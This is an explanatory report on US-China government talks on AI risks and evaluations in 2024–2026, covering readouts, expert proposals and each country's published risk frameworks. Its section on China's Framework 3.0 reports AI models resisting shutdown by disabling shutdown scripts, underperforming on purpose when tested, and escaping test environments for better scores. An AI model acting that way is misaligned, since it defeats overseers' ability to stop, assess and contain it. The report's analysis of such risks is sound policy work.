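# Whether the United States and China can agree on a list of leading AI risks and how to evaluate them

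## What the two governments have agreed to discuss so far

Most of the companies that build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are in the United States and China, and the two governments have discussed its dangers on and off since 2024. For the first two years, the official record consisted of one meeting in Geneva and one sentence about nuclear weapons. In 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. The two countries now have a formal AI dialogue and have agreed to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. As of early December 2026, they have no public list of AI risks and no common way to measure them.

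Diplomats call official talks between governments *track one*. *Track two* talks are unofficial, involve experts and former officials, and bind no government. If serving officials join in a private capacity, the talks become *track 1.5*. After a track-one meeting, each government usually publishes a *readout*, its own summary of the conversation, which can leave out whatever that government finds awkward. There is no joint text on AI, so most of what outsiders know about the US-China talks comes from comparing readouts.

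A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. For example, testers might record how far a model gets in breaking into a replica of a company's network, or have biologists grade its help with growing a dangerous virus.

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk, but not on a list of AI risks or on tests for them. Agreeing to talk means settling who meets, when, and under what broad heading. Agreeing on a list means that both governments name the same risks as common concerns, either in one text or in two that match. Agreeing on tests also requires both to accept a way of finding out whether a particular model poses a listed risk, and what result would be serious enough to act on. Officials can meet for years under the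 heading of "AI risks" without writing down which ones they mean. Even if both governments list AI-assisted biological attacks, they may still have no way to settle a dispute over whether a given model makes such attacks easier.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. The talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but there was no second round during Biden's presidency. Before the talks, US officials told reporters that they planned to explain their own country's approach to AI risks, which included voluntary commitments from leading companies and required safety tests for AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a broader agenda of technological risks and global governance.

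Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from the make-up of the delegations that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

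That is an inference from who attended, but both governments' accounts of the meeting are consistent with it. The Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese also called it constructive, but protested against US restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on AI chips. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, which the Americans did not endorse. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project.

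Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi held their last meeting, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs notes that this was the first time the two countries had confirmed at leader level, in formal language, that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

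This statement is the closest thing in the official record to a risk that both governments have named together, but it is very narrow. It concerns how each country arranges its own nuclear chain of command. A government can honour it without testing any AI models, so it offers little guidance on how the two might evaluate a frontier model for something like hacking ability.

### Busan and Beijing, 2025 to May 2026

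According to Geopolitechs, the second Trump administration was lukewarm about reviving the AI talks, and the real negotiations over AI concerned chip exports and restrictions on computing power. Many observers had expected Trump to revive the talks when he returned to office in 2025. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House presented the outcome as a trade and economic deal in its fact sheet on the meeting, which The Nation reprinted as *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*.

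AI safety returned to the two governments' agenda in May 2026, when Trump made the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue.

The American side shared the news in television interviews. When Fox News asked Trump whether there might be shared "guardrails", he said it was "a little hard" to speak of them between competitors, but that he wanted some anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. This was a convenient starting point because a government can raise concerns about terrorists and criminals without accusing the other government of anything.

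Officials gave little detail over the next few months. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two sides were planning a dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), managing the risks of frontier models and protecting intellectual property were set to top the September summit's agenda, and Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to a fear of losing the AI race. On 7 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm that talks would take place within weeks. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to 凤凰网's news item *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

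### New York and Washington, September 2026

The talks took place as part of a trade negotiation on Sunday 20 September, when the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York to prepare for the summit. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says that the teams discussed it. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

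Western reports gave more detail about the discussions. The officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

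In 2024 security officials and diplomats ran the AI talks. In 2026 the US Treasury secretary and China's vice-premier for the economy led them, through the same mechanism that handles tariffs. That gives AI a regular place in a busy schedule of meetings and access to people close to both presidents. It also means that disputes over chips and trade could hold up the AI talks, and neither man's office tests AI models.

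Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published their lists of results within hours of each other, and both lists included the same two decisions on AI. They decided to establish a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange by or in November, and to set up a bilateral channel for incidents. The United States calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Others usually use the term for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, so the dialogue's name does not indicate what it will cover.

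Within days, each government had also said where the dialogue should or should not lead. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and repeated that China wants the UN to have a central role in governing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Each government had held much the same position in Geneva. These positions do not prevent a bilateral list of risks, but they make it harder to agree on its purpose.

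### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

Bessent put testing on the public agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He described the new dialogue as a way to protect both countries from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings, and confirmed that they were building the incident channel. He said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and expected a similar exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the remarks. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but an AFP preview of the summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, quotes the same words.

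Exchanging practices requires much less of the two governments than agreeing on tests. Each side could describe how it examines a model before release, what it looks for and who does the work, without changing its own practices. The exchange would still be useful, because an official who knows how the other country tests for biological or hacking risks can judge whether its results are meaningful. Bessent was also stating an American expectation, and the Chinese texts from September and November contain no matching sentence about testing.

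Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the APEC summit. A new US rule further limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the same day, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In the full Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, Xi called on both countries to "prevent the security risks of AI" and to make sure that AI always stays under human control. The readout and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) both report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the plan.

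Trump gave the American account the next day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", a clear shift from his doubts in May. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same appearance, Trump described the two countries as rivals, saying "Whoever wins SI wins," according to CBS News, as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

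Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC, also on 20 November, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to "major military actions", and later saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first wording would cover a drone choosing its target, while the other two might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

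No written statement released after the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster. The only evidence for it is therefore the account of one participant, who gave more than one version. The 2024 nuclear statement covered far less, but the White House announced it in a formal sentence that anyone could compare with later conduct. The leaders were able to agree on a joint text in Shenzhen when they wanted one. On 19 November, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that, according to Global Times, promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

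### What each government left out

The two governments' accounts of the 2026 meetings overlap less than the headlines suggest. The table shows what each said about AI. The American column relies on spoken remarks for Shenzhen because Washington appears not to have published its own readout by 20 November, judging by The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

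| Meeting | Only in the American account | Only in the Chinese account | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Keeping powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent, in an interview) | A formal announcement of a government dialogue on AI | Dates and a list of topics |
| New York, 20 September | A proposed alert system for AI incidents | The label "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism | Which risks the teams discussed |
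| Washington, 23–25 September | An agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | A firm month for the next exchange | Any named AI risk, any test, any definition of an "incident" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Preventing AI's "security risks"; AI always under human control | Any list of risks, any test |

The two governments' accounts differed most in May, when China announced an AI dialogue and the White House at first did not. The American fact sheet covered Boeing aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, Iran, and new boards for trade and investment. The news agency summary in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* does not mention an AI dialogue.

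The two governments' Washington texts match most closely. The sentence that sets up the dialogue is almost word for word the same in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which suggests that officials negotiated it. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the AI passage from the White House text.

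The two accounts still differ on timing and terminology. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese ministry "in November 2026". The White House also wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and does not mention such an agreement. Two days later, Guo still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". By November, the ministry had used both terms in its Shenzhen readout, in which Xi speaks of AI and Trump of "super intelligence".

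Neither September text defines "incident." It is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what one side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A model that accidentally breaks into a foreign hospital's computers would presumably qualify, but a stolen model or an AI-driven market crash might not.

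The Shenzhen readout also omits the dialogue created two months earlier and the incident channel, and it mentions human control only as a general principle. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include the military understanding that Bessent described, so the two accounts do not contradict each other. Beijing's silence may not mean much either. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* points out that the same readout leaves out chip controls, rare earths, the trade truce and the scandal at the chip maker Nvidia. Those were clearly live issues. But while only Washington has described the understanding in public, Chinese officials have nothing to carry out.

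The phrases "risks and benefits" and "security risks" appear in these official texts, but none of the texts lists the AI risks that the dialogue is meant to cover. American officials, especially Bessent, have given examples in spoken remarks. Both governments also name specific dangers in their domestic documents, but neither has issued such a list for the dialogue.

### The exchange due in November

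Sources differ on which meeting counts as the first. The September texts provide for a "next" exchange, which makes the New York talks the first, but some reports described the November session as the first. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when the new mechanism would hold its "first meeting" and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service. In October, officials and analysts expected the November session to take place around the APEC summit, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

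*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a short item on Taiwan's United Daily News site (聯合新聞網), then reported that both sides had confirmed they would hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November. The two teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics in person and online, under the trade consultation mechanism. The item names no official as the source of the date.

It is unclear whether the two sides met that day. No readout, list of participants or agenda had surfaced in either capital by early December. The promised November exchange was probably separate from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, because its date was eight days later and the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not describe it as the AI safety talks. AFP's preview, however, did treat the Shenzhen meeting as those talks.

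Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the most realistic goal for that session was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them within its own system. That conversation could produce a first draft of a shared list of risks, but only if the two governments wrote down what they heard.

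## What kind of agreement to seek

If American and Chinese officials wrote a list of AI risks, they would have to decide what it committed them to. They could use it only to share their concerns with each other, or they could use it to limit the models that companies may build. Most specialists who wrote about the dialogue in 2026 wanted the two governments to discuss particular dangers, but they disagreed about how binding the results should be.

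### The argument for a list

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. American and Chinese officials have come to AI talks with different problems in mind.
2. Technical talks need a bounded subject.
3. Neither government can compare precautions against a risk that it has not named.
4. Therefore, the two governments should name the risks that worry them both before they try to compare precautions.

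The Geneva talks of 2024 are good evidence that the two sides had different problems in mind. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, they "expected to have different conversations", the Americans about extreme risks and the Chinese about export controls. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, blames Beijing's motives. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he says he thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. If he is right, the mismatch came from a conflict of interests, and a list would not have resolved it.

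The gap may have narrowed since. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Christina Knight and Scott Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. China also has its own motive. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will build powerful hacking models, deny China access to them and leave its telecoms networks exposed.

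But outsiders cannot tell how far the two agendas now overlap, because China has not published one. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, made the same complaint in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She argued that Beijing's silence leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda. Asking both governments for a list would at least show where they differ.

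On limiting the subject of talks, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written before the Geneva talks, observed that "AI" often means nothing specific when Americans and Chinese discuss it, and can cover self-driving cars, face-swapping apps and "a potential robot apocalypse". Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* looked at earlier arrangements between the two countries, including military talks on safety at sea. It concluded that such dialogues can last if officials meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and see some value in taking part.

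Officials could narrow the scope without listing risks, though, by excluding topics or by picking an activity such as testing. Knight and Singer lean towards picking an activity, and want the two countries to discuss how they look for risks without disclosing what they find. In practice, officials discussing methods would soon have to name a specific risk. For example, Knight and Singer describe a secure laboratory experiment that measures whether AI guidance helps researchers make dangerous compounds faster than published literature would. That experiment would not test whether the same model could break into a power grid.

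The claim about comparing precautions is close to a truism, except that officials can explain, without naming any danger, who tests models, at what stage, and whether a regulator can block a release. They need a named danger to judge whether the testing is any good. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, imagines Chinese officials saying that they take a given risk "very seriously" and test for it. The Americans could not just take their word for it, but over a long conversation it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem.

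The premises therefore support naming risks early, but they do not show that the list must be public, that both governments must sign it, or that either must act on the risks listed.

### Four forms a list could take

The table sets out four possible forms, roughly in order of how much they ask of each government.

| Form | What a government must disclose | What the other can check | Cost of breaking it |
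|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists, exchanged for information | Its own priorities, many of them already public | Whether the list fits the government's domestic policy | Almost none, since it contains no promise |
| One short list of common concerns | The same, plus the risks it refuses to name | Whether both governments use the same words | Some embarrassment |
| A list with agreed tests and thresholds | Its test methods and some results | Results for any model its own testers can obtain | The other side can produce evidence of the breach |
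| Prohibited acts or limits on development | Little for a ban on acts; the work inside AI companies for a limit on development | Some acts, after the event; limits only with access to companies | Retaliation, and the end of the agreement |

**Separate lists** would be the easiest to produce, because each government could submit what it would have written anyway. They also suit the approach Daniel Castro argues for. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises his argument that the two countries can work together on technical safety without shared laws or aligned regulations. For instance, Chinese regulators have long prioritised stopping models from producing politically sensitive content. American officials would not adopt that as a common concern, but they could read it on a Chinese list and learn something about how Chinese testers spend their time.

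**A common list** would require both sides to remove items like that. Knight and Singer expect disagreement over what counts as a risk, but think the two governments could agree on a few severe dangers that plainly threaten both countries. Each side would also learn from the drafting what the other refused to include. But once the list was published, a government could ignore every risk on it without breaking a promise.

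**Tests and thresholds** would change that. A threshold is the test result, or the level of harm, at which a risk becomes serious enough to require action. But a good test for a dangerous ability can also serve as instructions for building it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety far more than they improve capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the danger of cooperating depends on the technical area.

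Biology may be one of the harder areas. Knight and Singer would let the two countries discuss laboratory security and harmless stand-ins for dangerous experiments, but not share the exact biological or chemical knowledge that makes a model unsafe. A precise threshold would have to refer to some of that knowledge, so the two governments might agree on how to run a biological test without agreeing on what result should alarm them.

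Checking results would also be lopsided. Chinese companies let anyone download almost all their models, so American testers can examine them without permission. US government researchers, for example, found that one DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. Chinese testers have no equivalent access to the strongest American systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive refused when a Chinese think tank asked to use Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Giving both sides equal rights to check results would therefore require a larger concession from the American side.

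**Prohibitions and limits** are harder to rank because they include both bans on certain government uses of AI and limits on what companies may develop. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A government could sign one without allowing inspections of AI laboratories, although its rival might struggle to prove who had carried out an attack. Limits on development would require far more intrusive checks, and McGuire thinks any agreement of this kind would be impossible to verify at present.

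A prohibition is not always harder for governments to accept than a test. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons ruled out letting AI decide whether to use them, but it required no disclosure or inspection because neither government wanted to give a machine that decision anyway.

### Where the proposals fall

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, want the United States and China to agree on a "short, manageable list" of risks without taking on obligations. The list might begin with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Technical experts from both governments would meet often to compare how they test for and reduce these risks. Neither side would give anything up in return for the other's cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out a treaty and even shared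 norms as goals, and would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had already made much the same case before the May summit, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. They cited the Cold War, when American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. The precedent shows that rivals can share sensitive technical methods. But it fits their proposal less well than they suggest, because those methods were meant to check compliance with arms control agreements.

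Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes an approach that requires less jointly agreed text. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two share warnings and testing practices, and any binding agreement is a bonus. Separate lists of risks would be enough for this approach. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow his word "parallel", but they also want the two countries to reach a common understanding of risk.

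Knight and Singer go further still. They want the two countries to share an understanding of the worst dangers and coordinate how they test for them, including how they organise *red teams*, groups that attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. They do not propose common thresholds. Xiao's proposal is similarly ambitious. She thinks the two sides could converge on evaluation methods, risk classification and expectations for testing before release.

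Other Chinese scholars attach conditions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, reports the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. She favours exchanges on incident reports and model evaluation, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" a risk framework that the United States alone had defined. Her warning applies to any list of risks drafted only by American officials.

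Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, wants more than an exchange. In the DigiChina forum, he called for "guardrails, crisis channels, and defensive cooperation" and suggested that Washington consider helping China protect its critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander quote a more detailed version of his proposal, in which the two governments run a crisis mechanism and define red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Those red lines would amount to a list of prohibited acts, which MacCarthy and Schonander consider too much to hope for in the next phase of talks.

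They also cite McGuire as someone who would use the dialogue to seek limits on development, but his article is more cautious. He thinks an effective agreement would constrain China's AI development, and that Beijing might one day accept it in return for modest constraints on the United States. But he wrote that Trump's aim in Beijing should be "to create the conditions for such an agreement down the road". He would do this by tightening export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24. In the meantime, he supports a dialogue confined to safety. So for the next few meetings, he, MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to do much the same thing.

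The most ambitious proposal came just before the September talks, in the Center for American Progress report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Pacing the frontier" means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that methods of control can keep up. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, who wrote the report, wanted officials to set up a working group on pacing, though they did not expect a treaty. They also wanted officials to define a "genuine security threat", a threshold that would oblige both countries to slow development if it were reached in future.

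They took the phrase from a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television, which wanted the talks to separate genuine threats from "merely technological competition". According to the Center for American Progress, China has also suggested joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Officials in both countries were less receptive to pacing itself. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China's foreign ministry dismissed American technology leaders' calls for pacing as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

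Some Americans would accept only the loosest arrangements, or none. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports continuous dialogue and voluntary norms, but says officials should never agree to binding commitments or "verifiable metrics". That would rule out agreed thresholds as well as limits. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor he would be wary of even a channel for talks, because he thought it would likely involve intellectual property theft.

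The US government's position is unclear. After the New York talks, Bessent said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", which sounds like support for a common list. In November Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

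### Exchange or negotiation

Most of the American proposals would keep chips out of the talks. McGuire, who wants tougher export controls, agrees on this with Sheehan, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan's reason is that AI safety is an unsolved and changing problem, and a government that works on it only as a concession to a rival will do it badly.

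This is a good argument against trading safety for chips. It is weaker against trading one safety measure for another, because some precautions only make sense if both countries take them. If the United States checks whether its models could help a terrorist make a pathogen, Americans are safer even if China does nothing. But if the United States delays a powerful model for six months while researchers work out how to control it, and Chinese companies carry on, the United States loses part of its lead and the danger may arrive anyway. Bessent's remark about pausing follows this reasoning.

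Whether exchange or negotiation is better depends partly on which dangers matter most. Parallel action suits misuse by criminals and terrorists, which each government has its own reasons to prevent. It is much less suited to a race in which both sides would prefer to slow down but neither will go first. The Center for American Progress puts loss of human control over advanced models at the top of the agenda, which is why it wants to discuss the pace of development. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

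Even so, there is little sign that Beijing would negotiate limits now. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms control for weakening the Soviet Union. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a similar view expressed in Beijing. When its author mentioned the nuclear coordination that the Americans and Soviets had built up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." In the preview published by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP in November that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

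Exchanging practices is therefore a more realistic place to start than agreeing on limits, even for those who think limits will eventually be necessary. It would also give later negotiators some idea of what the other side can measure.

### Would a list without duties change anything?

One objection to a common list with no obligations is that it would change little. Both governments already name AI dangers in their own documents, and repeating some of them in a joint document would not fund a test or delay a release. The list might even do harm by letting both governments claim progress while their companies raced ahead. McGuire doubts that dialogue alone would change Beijing's outlook, although he thinks it could build relationships for later negotiations.

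MacCarthy and Schonander reply by citing the 2024 nuclear statement. Neither government made its promise conditional on the other's. Each already thought that people, rather than AI, should control nuclear weapons, so officials only had to negotiate when and how to say so. The statement was still worth having. McGuire himself calls it "a sensible and important step", and Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, wants to build on it by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out more detailed controls.

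McGuire denies that the statement is a model for anything else. He argues that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because the two countries would not willingly give up the advantages of AI for any other military capability. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is some evidence against this view. If Trump and Xi did agree that people must be involved in major military decisions, they extended the nuclear principle much further, again without a bargain. According to The Straits Times, Bessent insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition". But the two countries have no agreed text, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clear.

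The nuclear example also supports MacCarthy and Schonander's argument less than they need it to. It shows that two governments can usefully declare a policy without bargaining over it, but a list of dangers doesn't declare a policy. The 2024 statement would have been worth very little if it had only named "AI in nuclear command" as a common concern.

The objection therefore holds for a list that only names risks, but fixing that does not require a treaty. Each government could add a sentence to every item saying what it already does about that risk. The United States might write that it tests its most capable models for help with biological weapons before release, and China might describe its own practice. Neither would ask anything of the other, but each would make a claim that the other's experts could question at the next meeting.

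## Which risks both governments already name

Officials could draft most of a shared list from texts their governments have already published. Neither government wrote its texts for the dialogue, and the texts differ in length, legal weight and which dangers come first. A risk that appears in both countries' texts may therefore matter far more to one government than to the other.

### The American texts

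The American texts are short and deal mainly with national security. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors (concealed ways into a system) in rival countries' AI.

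The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* a month later. Most of it is about building AI faster than other countries. Its passage on the dangers of frontier models singles out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and explosives. In the plan, the Trump administration also told officials to remove references to misinformation from the federal government's voluntary guide to AI risk, so it dropped that subject deliberately.

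Trump issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June 2026. Xiao says they emphasise cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, national security, military applications and the malicious use of advanced AI. She was arguing that the two governments are converging, so she had a reason to stress the parts that resemble Beijing's own positions, but her summary is close to what CAISI and the Action Plan had already covered.

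Bessent came closest to proposing an agenda for the dialogue itself. After the September summit, he said that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His first example is a case of *loss of control*, which broadly means that people cannot direct, oversee or stop an AI system. CAISI's examples did not include loss of control. Bessent's spoken remarks do not bind the administration, but he leads the American side of the talks.

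### The Chinese texts

China has published much more. Its main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and responses. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, has issued a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates version 3.0 to 14 September, nine days before Xi's state visit to Washington began.

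TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divided AI risks into two categories. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and equipment. Application risks come from the way people use AI, and include cyberattacks, crime and propaganda. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which are wider effects on areas such as jobs, energy and education, as explained in SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is and where and how widely people use it.

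Chinese texts usually group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with missiles. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or make them. Version 2.0 explains that models learn from broad collections of text that may contain basic weapons knowledge, and that some can also look up documents while they answer. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the drafters' fear that "extremists or terrorists" could use these abilities to make such weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that one proposed remedy is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training.

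The passages on loss of control have changed more. In 2024 and 2025 the drafters wrote that AI might one day replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) instead describes cases that the industry has reported. Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Some noticed that they were being tested and performed badly on purpose. Others broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to get better scores. The committee added a separate entry for agents that launch cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also wants work on common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

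The framework is not law, and Sheehan and Singer compare it to voluntary American guidance, although they expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer also conclude that version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese officials and companies, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later. That makes version 2.0 better evidence of what Chinese specialists think, since they had less reason to write for foreign approval.

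Version 3.0 has played more of a diplomatic role. The day after its release, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when reporters asked him about American researchers' warnings on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He also called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

Xi used similar language in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, one of whose four parts was about safety. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Xiao, and for countries to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. One of the principles in version 3.0 repeats this sequence almost word for word, so the drafters evidently took the speech as guidance. The conference chair's statement added a concern about terrorists, extremists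 and transnational criminal networks, the same kind of non-state actors that worry Bessent.

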